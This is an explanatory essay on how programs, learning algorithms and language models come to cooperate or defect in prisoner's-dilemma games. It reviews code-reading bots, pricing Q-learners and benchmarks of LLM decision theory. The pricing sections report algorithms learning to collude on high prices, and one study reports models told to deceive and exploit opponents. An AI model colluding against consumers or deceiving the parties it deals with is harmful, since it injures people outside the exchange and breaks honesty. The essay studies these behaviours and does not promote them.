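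A programmer can write FairBot without being able to predict what it will do. Its rule, "cooperate if I can prove that you will", could occur to anyone. Judging by Critch and colleagues' audiences, most computer scientists who thought of it would expect two copies to defect, but the copies would cooperate whether or not the programmer had heard of Löb's theorem. However, a programmer who hasn't heard of the theorem has little reason to submit FairBot, and might choose the friendlier-looking CUPOD instead.

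Knowing the theorem also saves computing time. A search through every possible proof takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length. But Critch and colleagues point out that two DUPOCs can cooperate in a fraction of a second if the programmer makes the search start with the right proof.

Oesterheld's program seems to require the least theory to write. A programmer might start with the rule "do whatever the other program would do to me", find that two copies never finish, and add a random exit. The program has to cooperate when it exits. If it defects instead, two copies always defect, because each one repeats the defection at the end of the chain. But a programmer who didn't foresee this would discover it the first time they tested the program against itself.

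It therefore seems possible to write a robust cooperator without understanding evidential or functional decision theory. But the people who designed these programs knew a lot of logic and game theory, and Barasz and colleagues credit alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory with inspiring their work.

### Causal theorists can use these programs too

Players can accept causal decision theory and still cooperate in this way. The opponent's program reads yours before it chooses, so your choice of program causally affects its move. If your opponent has submitted FairBot, you get 3 by submitting FairBot and 1 by submitting DefectBot, so a causal decision theorist submits FairBot. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that this approach requires only the designers to be rational and doesn't specify how the program itself should reason.

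A causal theorist can submit FairBot, but FairBot doesn't choose as a causal theorist would. Given a proof that the opponent will cooperate, causal and evidential theorists would both defect, because they would score 5 instead of 3. FairBot cooperates when it finds such a proof. A functional theorist would also cooperate against another FairBot, because that FairBot's cooperation depends on what its opponent does.

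But the causal theorist has to submit the program before the game, and still defects against an exact copy when no commitment is possible. How often the theories disagree in practice therefore depends on how often players can make commitments that others can check.

### Handing the choice to a program

People may not need to do the reasoning themselves if a program can do it for them. Someone who has never heard of Löb's theorem could submit PrudentBot to play for them and agree to abide by the result. They wouldn't need to judge how the other person thinks or make their own thinking visible, because only the programs have to analyse each other. If the other person knows nothing about decision theory and submits CooperateBot, PrudentBot defects and the first person gets 5.

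One objection is that this only divides up the work. PrudentBot models its opponent, the arena where the programs play ensures that they see each other's real code, and the researchers who designed PrudentBot understood the theory. According to this objection, robust cooperation for reasons of decision theory needs all three. Two people without a computer might not manage it, even if both knew the theory well. People who can set up an arena for a real dilemma, and trust each other to abide by the result, could probably have cooperated without one.

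Supporters of delegation can reply that a program's choice has real consequences once people authorize the program to act for them. In some settings, the system that runs the programs can enforce the result, so the players don't have to trust each other to obey it.

The objection holds for the arena. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if players can change what their programs do without changing what the opponent's program reads, the only equilibria are those of the original game, which here means mutual defection. Two people who merely tell each other that they accept functional decision theory are in much the same position.

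Programs don't need complete information about their opponents to cooperate, however. In one set of simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs received partial information and cooperated if they assigned at least an 80% probability to facing an opponent they would cooperate with. Every population ended in mutual defection when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was, and in full cooperation when it removed 48%. Learning algorithms can also use partial information, such as a similarity score.

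The objection is weaker when applied to the researchers. They understood the theory when they designed PrudentBot, but someone might also have found the program by trial and error. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated selection among eight ready-made programs that could read each other's code in full, including DUPOC, CUPOD, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Every population they tried became fully cooperative, or about 96% of them did if the unsolved problem about proof lengths has a different answer. In a population of DUPOCs, no other program in the set earned more than DUPOC. Selection can therefore spread a robust cooperator without anyone understanding it, but here people had already written the program.

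### Tournaments with visible source code

In 2013, a member of the web forum LessWrong organised a tournament in which programs received each other's code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, gave a sample entry that cooperates if the opponent would cooperate with a particular program that always cooperates. This avoids endless simulation because the test program doesn't simulate anyone. But an opponent can pass the test and still defect against the entry, as one of the eight programs in Duclaux and colleagues' study does. It cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot, so it cooperates with the test program but defects against the entry.

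There were 21 entries, some of them intricate. Glass (2026) recalls in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the top three ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The winner was biased towards defection. Random play may have done well because a simulation can't reliably predict it. Suppose a program runs its opponent once and copies the result. With the usual payoffs, an opponent that always defects scores 1 against this program, while one that tosses a fair coin averages 2.25, because the simulated toss and the real one are independent.

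A second tournament, in 2014, made simulation easier by using a programming language with a built-in, safe way to run the opponent's code. The eleven programs played a repeated game, so they could also cooperate simply by responding to earlier moves. One didn't use simulation and started out playing something like tit for tat.

The 2013 result suggests that writing a good program of this kind is hard, even for people interested enough to enter such a tournament. But much of the difficulty lay in interpreting strangers' code, which could be written in any way. An entrant could understand all three decision theories perfectly and still fail to interpret that code.

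### Language models as programmers and readers

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of other players' code, which avoids the need for a formal proof. How well this works depends on how accurately a model can predict what a program will do.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could predict a program's behavior from its code. They used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on programs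 that made random choices.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. They told some copies simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Each program played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The models then saw each other's code and wrote new programs, ten times in all.

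The first programs examined their opponents' code the most while playing. Later ones mostly stopped doing this and became simpler, ending up as variants of tit for tat. The deceptive models exploited the cooperative ones only moderately. In simulations of selection based on the payoffs, a population of cooperative models was stable, and so was a population of deceptive ones.

With ten rounds to play, a program can reward and punish its opponent without reading any code, so these models had an ordinary causal reason to cooperate. Their simple programs don't show whether the models would have found something like FairBot for a one-shot game. The models had probably also seen tit for tat in their training data, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that such material may have influenced the programs.

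Glass tested one-shot cooperation by replacing the programs with short documents in plain English. One player has 60 units of money and either shares them equally or takes everything, after a language model has read both players' documents and decided what the first player's strategy implies. Each pair of strategies plays twice, with the roles reversed. Because Glass assumes that extra money matters less the more a player has, the two games together form a prisoner's dilemma:

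| | The other shares | The other takes |
|---|---|---|
| **You share** | you 6.87, other 6.87 | you 3.43, other 7.54 |
| **You take** | you 7.54, other 3.43 | you 4.11, other 4.11 |

The best of the nine strategies was Mirror, which shares with another player if and only if that player would share with it. Based on the decisions Glass reports, it averaged about 6.56 per pairing, compared with 5.34 for a strategy that always shared and 4.49 for one that always took. A strategy that also refused to share with overly generous players came a close second.

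Mirror is essentially FairBot written as an English sentence. When two Mirrors meet, their instructions allow them both to share or both to take, and Löb's theorem doesn't determine which happens because neither searches for a proof. Claude Opus 4.6, which judged the games, decided that they would share. Someone could write Mirror without knowing any logic or decision theory, but its success depends on the model that reads it resolving the ambiguity in favour of cooperation.

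## Algorithms that learn by trial and error

FairBot cooperates because someone wrote a rule that makes it cooperate. In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes only a procedure for learning. The program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and comes to favour actions that have led to higher rewards. In a prisoner's dilemma, the reward is the program's own payoff. The simplest learners contain no decision theory and don't represent the other player as a decision-maker.

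### Pricing programs that learned not to compete

Much of the research on whether such learners cooperate comes from economists who study prices. Two firms that sell similar goods are in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since each gains by undercutting the other but both earn less if both do it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two programs set prices in a simulated market. In each period, each program chose one of 15 prices after seeing what both had charged in the previous period.

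The programs used a method called Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will eventually follow each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by choosing at random. It then moves the estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the sum of the reward it just received and the discounted value of the best action in the new situation. With 225 possible pairs of past prices and 15 actions, each program had 3,375 estimates to learn.

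The programs explored less over time, and at typical settings they took about 850,000 periods to settle on stable strategies. Their profits were then between 70% and 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, though nobody had told them to collude and they couldn't communicate. Programs made only modest extra profits if they had no memory, and so couldn't punish a price cut, or if they gave little weight to the future.

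Calvano and colleagues also forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their old level. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish defection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can reach collusive prices much faster, at least in some runs.

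### From constant defection to cooperation

The pricing game is too complicated for anyone to prove why this happens, but *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof for a simpler case. A Q-learner that remembers only the last round plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself that uses the same table. Under certain conditions, it goes from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects if they made different ones.

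With the usual payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift isn't an equilibrium, because a player who defects once against it gets 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation but with more of it sooner. If a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, cooperation is better as long as the next round counts for more than half as much as the current one.

Suppose it counts for 0.6 as much. Constant mutual defection is then worth 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, and constant mutual cooperation is worth 7.5. Suppose also that the learner never explores, moves each estimate a tenth of the way to its new value, and starts after a round of mutual defection with these estimates:

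| What happened last round | Estimate for cooperating | Estimate for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 4 | 4.5 |
| Both cooperated | 5 | 6 |

After a round in which the players made different moves, defecting also has the higher estimate. The learner therefore begins by always defecting, and then goes through three phases:

1. **Constant defection.** Both copies defect and get 1. The new value for defecting is 1 + 0.6 × 4.5, or 3.7, so the estimate drops from 4.5 to 4.42. It keeps dropping towards 2.5, and after eight rounds it is below 4, the estimate for cooperating.
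2. **Alternation.** Both copies now cooperate after mutual defection, and get 3. But after mutual cooperation, defecting still has the higher estimate, so they defect again. As they go back and forth, that estimate falls from 6, and after twelve more rounds it is below 5.
3. **Constant cooperation.** Both copies now cooperate after mutual cooperation too. The estimate for doing so climbs from 5 towards 7.5, so they never go back.

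The learner stops defecting because its initial estimates for defection were too high and experience corrected them. It tries cooperating because its initial estimate for cooperation was also too high. If the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection had started at 2, the learner would have defected forever.

Sharing a table also matters because the learner and its copy switch to cooperation in the same round, so neither ever cooperates alone. Bertrand and colleagues prove a similar result for learners that explore a little and learn slowly, but cooperation disappeared when their learners took the lower-rated action 20% of the time.

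### Learners with separate tables

Two firms would normally have separate programs, which might have to keep exploring in case the market changed. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, studied this case in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Such programs never settle permanently on one strategy, so the researchers asked how much of the time the programs cooperate.

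Their formula compares how easily random exploration can dislodge win-stay, lose-shift and constant defection. When exploration is rare, it predicts that cooperative strategies will dominate only if the weight of the next round relative to the current one exceeds (T + P − R − S)/(R − P), with the payoffs labelled as before. The usual payoffs give a threshold of 1.5, which is impossible to exceed because the next round never counts for more than the current one. If a lone defector gets 4, the threshold is 1, so the formula predicts that separate learners will mostly defect in the same game where the copies above learned to cooperate in about twenty rounds. If a lone defector gets 3.5, the threshold is 0.75, but it rises to about 0.97 if the learners choose at random a tenth of the time.

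Meylahn and Schäfer checked the formula in simulations of 13,680 combinations of payoffs and settings. It predicted very well when mutual defection would take up most of the time, and less well when mutual cooperation would.

### Cooperation with only one partner

Even when separate learners cooperate, they may not have learned a strategy that works with anyone else. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the pricing experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, stopped them from learning further, and gave them new partners from other pairs. The programs' prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels with their original partners to 13% with new ones.

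The apparent punishment also looked less like a strategy. A program responded to a rival's price rise much as it did to a price cut, although a rise does it no harm. In 89% of pairs, every possible pair of past prices eventually led back to the same pattern, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Against an opponent that played Grim and started at a cooperative price, 77% of the programs undercut it within four periods and permanently lost its cooperation.

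Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a single price cut usually doesn't pay. But the best longer plan for exploiting the partner would have raised a program's profits by 17.5% on average. The programs kept prices high because they stopped exploring before finding such a plan.

This cooperation is therefore not robust, but it arose without anyone understanding why it would. Q-learning was originally a method for a single decision-maker in an environment with fixed rules. Calvano and colleagues started their programs with the estimates that would be right against an opponent who chose at random, which a programmer could do without having heard of the prisoner's dilemma. Bertrand and colleagues, by contrast, worked out which starting estimates would lead to cooperation.

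### Learners that anticipate learning

Another common method, the policy gradient, uses no table of estimates. The learner directly adjusts the probabilities of its actions in the direction that would most increase its expected reward. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tried this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player lost 1 point per round if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector lost nothing and the cooperator lost 3. Each learner adjusted its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

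Pairs of ordinary learners lost 1.98 points a round on average, which means they nearly always ended in mutual defection. This happened even though future rounds mattered a lot, with each worth 0.96 as much as the one before. They defected because each learner treats the other's current behaviour as fixed. Learners with random probabilities barely respond to each other, so both learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate. Cooperation fell at first in Axelrod's simulated evolution in much the same way.

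Foerster and colleagues changed the learner's objective. Let *x* be the learner's probabilities, *y* the other player's, and V(*x*, *y*) the learner's expected reward. An ordinary learner changes *x* to increase V(*x*, *y*). Their learner, LOLA, changes *x* to increase V(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*), where Δ*y* is the next adjustment an ordinary learner would make in the other player's position. Δ*y* depends on *x*. If LOLA rewards cooperation, the other player learns to cooperate more, and LOLA benefits.

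Pairs of LOLA learners lost only 1.06 points a round, and 81% of the learned strategies resembled tit for tat. The researchers also let the two kinds of learner play each other:

| | The other is an ordinary learner | The other is a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| **You use an ordinary learner** | you −1.99, other −1.99 | you −1.54, other −1.28 |
| **You use a LOLA learner** | you −1.28, other −1.54 | you −1.04, other −1.04 |

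A player does better with LOLA whatever the other player uses, and both players do best when both use it. The choice between these two ways of learning is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, and a selfish designer who knew the table would choose LOLA.

LOLA's designers had to understand that the other player learns, and that an agent's own behaviour affects what that player learns. This is causal reasoning, and they didn't need evidential or functional decision theory. They also didn't write tit for tat into the program.

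The method requires the other player's probabilities, or an estimate of them based on its behaviour. In a game where two players gather coins and harm each other by taking coins of the other's colour, LOLA learners with full information took their own colour about 80% of the time. Those that had to estimate the probabilities did so about 60% of the time, only a little better than taking coins indiscriminately.

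When LOLA plays itself, each learner also wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each learner tries to shape the other without allowing for being shaped in return. *LOQA* (2024) describes several later methods that try to fix this or make the learning more stable. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) says that methods in this family, including several from 2024, often still assume that the other players don't anticipate anyone's learning.

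### Cooperating on a similarity score

All of these learners play repeated games. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, proposes a way to cooperate in one-shot games that needs much less information than the opponent's code. Two people each choose a policy to play for them, and each policy receives a single number that measures how differently the two policies make this decision. A mediator might supply the number, or the policies might detect that they share a code base.

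In one example, each policy cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than its threshold. That number is the gap between the two policies' thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each policy. The payoffs are again 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 4 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator.

If both people choose a threshold of 1, the number never exceeds it, so both policies always cooperate. Suppose you lower yours to 0.9 so that your policy sometimes defects. The gap is now 0.1, so your policy cooperates 80% of the time and the other cooperates 90% of the time. Your defections raise your average payoff by 0.2, but the other policy's defections lower it by 0.3, so you get 2.9 instead of 3. Neither person can gain by changing their threshold from 1, so both choosing 1 is an equilibrium. Another equilibrium is for both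 to choose a threshold of 0 or less, which makes both policies always defect.

Whether the signal supports full cooperation also depends on the size of the temptation. If a lone defector got the usual 5, lowering your threshold to 0.9 would raise your average to 3.08, so this signal would no longer support full cooperation.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, players can reach any outcome in which each gets at least what they could secure against a hostile opponent. Players with full access to each other's code can reach the same outcomes, including lopsided ones, such as one player always cooperating while the other cooperates two-thirds of the time. But if the measure meets some natural conditions, such as being lowest for exact copies, a game like the one above has only one best equilibrium, which gives both players the same payoff.

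The proofs show that cooperative equilibria exist, but they don't show that a learner will find one. The researchers also trained neural networks in more complex games, where two networks took turns learning the best response to each other. Randomly initialized networks generally ended in mutual defection. Networks first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random policies found equilibria with partial cooperation.

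These results are some of the better evidence that one-shot cooperation needs a designer who understands it. Trial and error alone did not produce cooperation, but it partly succeeded after people who knew the theory had chosen what the algorithms would practise. However, the experiments covered only some ways of learning, and another process might produce the same early habits by accident.

A causal decision theorist can use this method, just as they can use programs that read code, because their choice of policy affects the number the other policy receives. The policies themselves come close to theory-based cooperation, since they cooperate more when the other policy decides more like they do.

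### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues get one-shot cooperation without any such signal. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* predict everything that will happen, including their own actions, whereas most reinforcement learners treat themselves as separate from the world they are learning about. The agents consider many hypotheses about the whole "universe", each describing the agent, its surroundings and any other players.

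The argument for cooperation starts with the agent giving simpler hypotheses a higher probability. A universe with two similar agents takes less information to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent initially gives some weight to the possibility that others work as it does. When it considers cooperating, it treats that choice as evidence about the universe, which raises the probability of hypotheses in which similar agents also cooperate. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward. With the usual payoffs, it would cooperate in a single game if it put the probability that the other agent makes the same choice above 5/7.

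The last step applies evidential decision theory. An agent that followed causal decision theory could make the same predictions and still defect. Self-prediction provides evidence that the players are linked, but the designers had to decide that the agent should act on that evidence, so in that respect these agents implement a theory that their designers understood.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if an agent's hypotheses include the true universe, its predictions become accurate and its behaviour approaches an equilibrium relative to its own beliefs. Their most general agents consider every computable universe, which no real computer could do, so the work describes an ideal for designers to approximate.

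### What the learner compares

A learner's trained behaviour may conform to a decision theory even if nobody built one into it. Suppose a learner plays one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with the usual payoffs against a partner that knows its policy and copies it. If the learner cooperates with probability *c*, so does the partner, but their random draws are independent.

A Q-learner compares the rewards that follow each action. After cooperating, it averages 3*c*. After defecting, it averages 5*c* + (1 − *c*), or 1 + 4*c*. Defecting averages 1 + *c* more at every value of *c*, so the learner and its partner defect more and more and end up with 1 each.

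A different learner might try whole policies and compare their average rewards. A policy of cooperating with probability *c* earns 1 + 3*c* − *c*², the formula Hofstadter used for players who reason alike. The reward is highest when *c* is 1, so this learner ends up cooperating and gets 3.

The result also changes if the partner copies each move and not just the probabilities. A Q-learner then finds that cooperating always yields a payoff of 3 and defecting always yields 1.

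| What the learner compares | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single actions, when both players are at *c* = 0.5 and draw separately | 1.5 | 3 | To defect |
| Single actions, when the partner always makes the same move | 3 | 1 | To cooperate |
| Whole policies, when the partner adopts the same policy | 3 | 1 | To cooperate |

The learner that defects conforms to causal decision theory, and the two that cooperate conform to evidential and functional decision theory. The reward is the same in all three cases. A developer who trains many versions of a program and keeps the one that scores best against its own copy is comparing whole policies, perhaps without having thought about decision theory.

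In 2021, James Bell and colleagues showed that, under some assumptions, learners that estimate the value of actions in an environment that responds to their policies can settle only on "ratifiable" ones. A policy is ratifiable if no other action looks better once the environment has responded to it. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, as a causal decision theorist would.

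Random exploration can stop even an agent designed to use evidential decision theory from cooperating. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on decision theory, describes such an agent playing an opponent that tries to predict and imitate it. The opponent can't foresee the agent's occasional random defections, so they earn high rewards. The agent learns from these rewards to favor defection, the opponent learns to expect it, and cooperation breaks down.

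### Whether success favours a theory

Competition between agents might still favour evidential or functional decision theory, because agents that cooperate with their copies earn more than agents that don't. But a causal decision theorist who expects to meet copies can earn just as much by committing in advance to cooperate with them, for example by submitting FairBot.

Supporters of functional decision theory can reply that their agents don't need to anticipate the situation. This is an advantage if two agents' decisions are already linked when they meet. But merely accepting the same theory doesn't create such a link, since two agents may model the situation differently or notice different evidence about each other.

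We also can't expect capable agents to adopt one of these theories just because it is better, since the theories differ on what counts as doing better. Agents succeed or fail in competition because of what they do, and a causal theorist who has made the right commitments acts the same way as a functional theorist. The two would act differently only in a situation the causal theorist hadn't prepared for, so how strongly competition favours either theory depends on how often such situations arise between agents whose choices are linked.

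## Language models that can both state the theory and play

A large language model can explain functional decision theory and then play the prisoner's dilemma. An experimenter can ask it what a theory recommends, whether it agrees, and what it would choose. The answers separately measure whether the model knows the theory, endorses it and acts on it. The experimenter can also retrain the model and see whether its knowledge, endorsement or choices change.

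Developers train these models on text that includes much of what people have written about the prisoner's dilemma. If a model cooperates for reasons of decision theory, it probably picked up those reasons from people who understood them. So although language models can help show whether a player's understanding affects its choices, they are poor evidence that cooperation can arise without anyone understanding the reasons for it.

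### Ten rounds with a known end

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. One was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The models were given the number of rounds and the full history of play. The instructions gave the two moves neutral names such as "Option J". Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

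The models differed far less in strategic skill than in how often they cooperated. The standard deviation of their scores was 6% of the average in games that reward coordination, and 11% on a measure of strategic depth, which includes how far a model reasons about other players' reasoning. The best predictor of a model's cooperation was the company that made it. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated 69% to 71.5% of the time. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models.

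The last round is the most revealing because nobody can retaliate after it. Against an opponent that always cooperates, a player who defects only in the last round earns 32 points and the opponent earns 27. People usually cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to round nine and never in round ten, much as Kreps and his colleagues would expect of a selfish player protecting its reputation. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, while GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

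Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated at the end, which fear of retaliation can't explain. Its written reasoning referred to fairness and mutual benefit, which suggests something closer to kindness than to decision theory. Affonso thinks the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but can't rule out that it doesn't apply backward induction.

### One-shot games and the effect of reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each model played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma 100 times.

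| Developer and models | Cooperated without extended reasoning | Cooperated with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 | 96 |

Before comparing these pairs, Li and Shirado varied how many reasoning steps a single model took. In a one-shot public goods game, GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly, but 33% when it worked through fifteen steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The extra steps may therefore have given it a selfish goal as well as more time to think.

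In ten-round public goods games, the reasoning model o1 earned more points than the more cooperative GPT-4o players in its group. But groups of four o1 players averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o players.

By 2026, the difference in play between models with and without reasoning had largely disappeared. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six recent models to maximise their own points in four kinds of social dilemma. In the one-shot versions, the models consistently defected, with or without reasoning.

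The models cooperated again when Tewolde and colleagues changed the rules to make cooperation worthwhile. In different versions, the players met repeatedly, could see how a new partner had treated others, could hand their choice to a mediator, or could sign a contract. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the lone cooperator gets 0. If the players sign a contract requiring a lone defector to give the cooperator 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does.

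Contracts and mediators worked best, and repetition was much less effective when partners varied. The models mostly gave self-interest as the reason for their choices. A causal decision theorist would approve of all this cooperation, so these experiments don't show how a model responds to a link between choices that neither player can influence.

### Telling a model how similar its partner is

The August 2026 study *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* told models about such a link. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in the contract example. The instructions gave each model a percentage for how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, meaning how alike the two were in reasoning about the same strategic problem. They also stated that both players wanted to maximise their own points and had seen this information. The percentage went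 from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and each model answered ten times at each step.

| Model | What happened as similarity rose from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from always defecting to always cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Made the same change more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also went from always defecting to always cooperating |
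| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperation rose to 70% at a similarity of 80%, then fell to zero |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Always defected |
| GPT-4o | Mixed the two moves at every score, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

The six models that changed completely reached full cooperation at similarities between 60% and 80%. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

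Whether evidential decision theory recommends cooperating at a given score depends on what the score means. If it is the chance *s* that the other player copies your choice, and they otherwise cooperate with a fixed probability *y*, then cooperating earns an average of 2*s* + 2(1 − *s*)*y* and defecting earns an average of 1 + 2(1 − *s*)*y*. The second term is the same in both, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 1/2. If the score is instead the chance that the two choices match, the threshold is 3/4, by the formula given earlier.

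The models used both interpretations. At 60%, Gemini worked out the threshold of 1/2 and cooperated. At 80%, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the matching interpretation, compared 1.6 points for cooperating with 1.4 for defecting, and cooperated. At 40%, Qwen assumed that a partner who didn't copy it would defect, compared 0.8 points for cooperating with 1.0 for defecting, and defected. At exactly 50%, Kimi found that the two options tied, and it cooperated in one answer and defected in another.

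GPT-5.4 mini defected even against a partner that was 100% similar, arguing that defection is dominant and that a partner who reasons the same way will see this too. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same argument at 100%, which may be why its cooperation fell sharply there. Causal decision theorists make the same argument against Hofstadter's superrationality.

Another language model also checked the written reasoning for 17 possible justifications. All the models gave heavy weight to their own payoff and rarely mentioned the players' combined payoff. Superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers.

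A model's written reasoning doesn't always show why it made its choice, but the results of changing the payoffs support this account. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold, and it made little difference to the models' choices. Giving each player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperates lowers the threshold from 50% to 20% on the copying interpretation. In this game and one with a larger bonus, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%. When Gemini reasoned longer in the original game, it switched sharply to cooperation at 50%, the theory's threshold.

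Reasoning therefore doesn't always reduce cooperation. Li and Shirado's models had no information about a link between the players, so reasoning carefully led most of them to the dominance argument. Gemini had a similarity score, and more reasoning brought its choices closer to those of an evidential decision theorist. In earlier experiments with similarity scores, randomly initialised neural networks generally learned to defect, whereas most of these language models used the score without practice at the game.

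These results may not hold for the strongest models, because the researchers chose fairly cheap ones to keep costs down. Cooperation was also much rarer in a three-player public goods game. If each of two partners has an independent 50% chance of copying you, the chance that both do is only 25%.

### Scores made from noise

A similarity score is a reason to cooperate only if it helps predict how the other player will choose. The researchers tested whether models account for this by telling five of them where the score supposedly came from. The sources included tests of moral judgment, personality and expert knowledge, along with die rolls and coin tosses.

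Gemini and Claude cooperated when a high score measured agreement between random sequences of dice rolls or coin flips, which is no evidence of how anyone plays. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these scores, but when the score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. People can make a similar mistake, since they are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday.

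The models' choices also depended on how similarity was worded. An evidential decision theorist should treat a partner who is "20% different" like one who is "80% similar". Gemini did, but Gemma then cooperated only when the partner was 0% different, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

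The researchers then calculated real similarity scores by comparing the models' answers to existing tests, and had the models play each other. With scores from a test of moral choices, the average payoff was 1.73, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation. With scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which the models often disagreed, it was 1.02. When the models instead judged the similarity themselves, after reading each other's answers and reasoning on that exam, they rated it higher than the calculated scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62.

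The average payoff can also be high when one model exploits the others. GPT-5.4 mini defects at every similarity score, yet the other models generally received high similarity scores with it. If the other four always cooperated and each model played all five, including a copy of itself, the overall average would be 1.8, but GPT-5.4 mini would average 2.6 and the others 1.6.

I think the best of these models come closer to theory-based cooperation than the people in the experiments described earlier, because their choices change with both the link and the payoffs, roughly in line with the theory. But their cooperation isn't robust. Although they can do the calculation, they often rely on a number that is little or no evidence of what their partner will do.

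### What models know and what they endorse

DTBench, a set of 537 multiple-choice questions from a team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests knowledge of decision theory separately from agreement with it. Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions. According to Epoch AI, which tracks models' results, 407 of them measure capability and have objectively correct answers. One might ask what causal decision theory recommends in a given situation. The other 130 measure attitudes, such as whether a model would itself take one box in Newcomb's problem. Random guessing would score 40% on the capability questions, and the team believes that a perfect player could get close to 100%.

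David Lewis would have done very well on the capability questions while rejecting the evidential answers, but language models tend not to combine the two. In 2026, researchers who work on the benchmark reported that the better a model does on the capability questions, the less it favours causal decision theory. The correlation was 0.97 for Anthropic's Claude models, 0.55 for OpenAI's and 0.8 for all models together. Differences in capability therefore account for about 94% of the variation in attitudes among Claude models, but only about 30% among OpenAI's.

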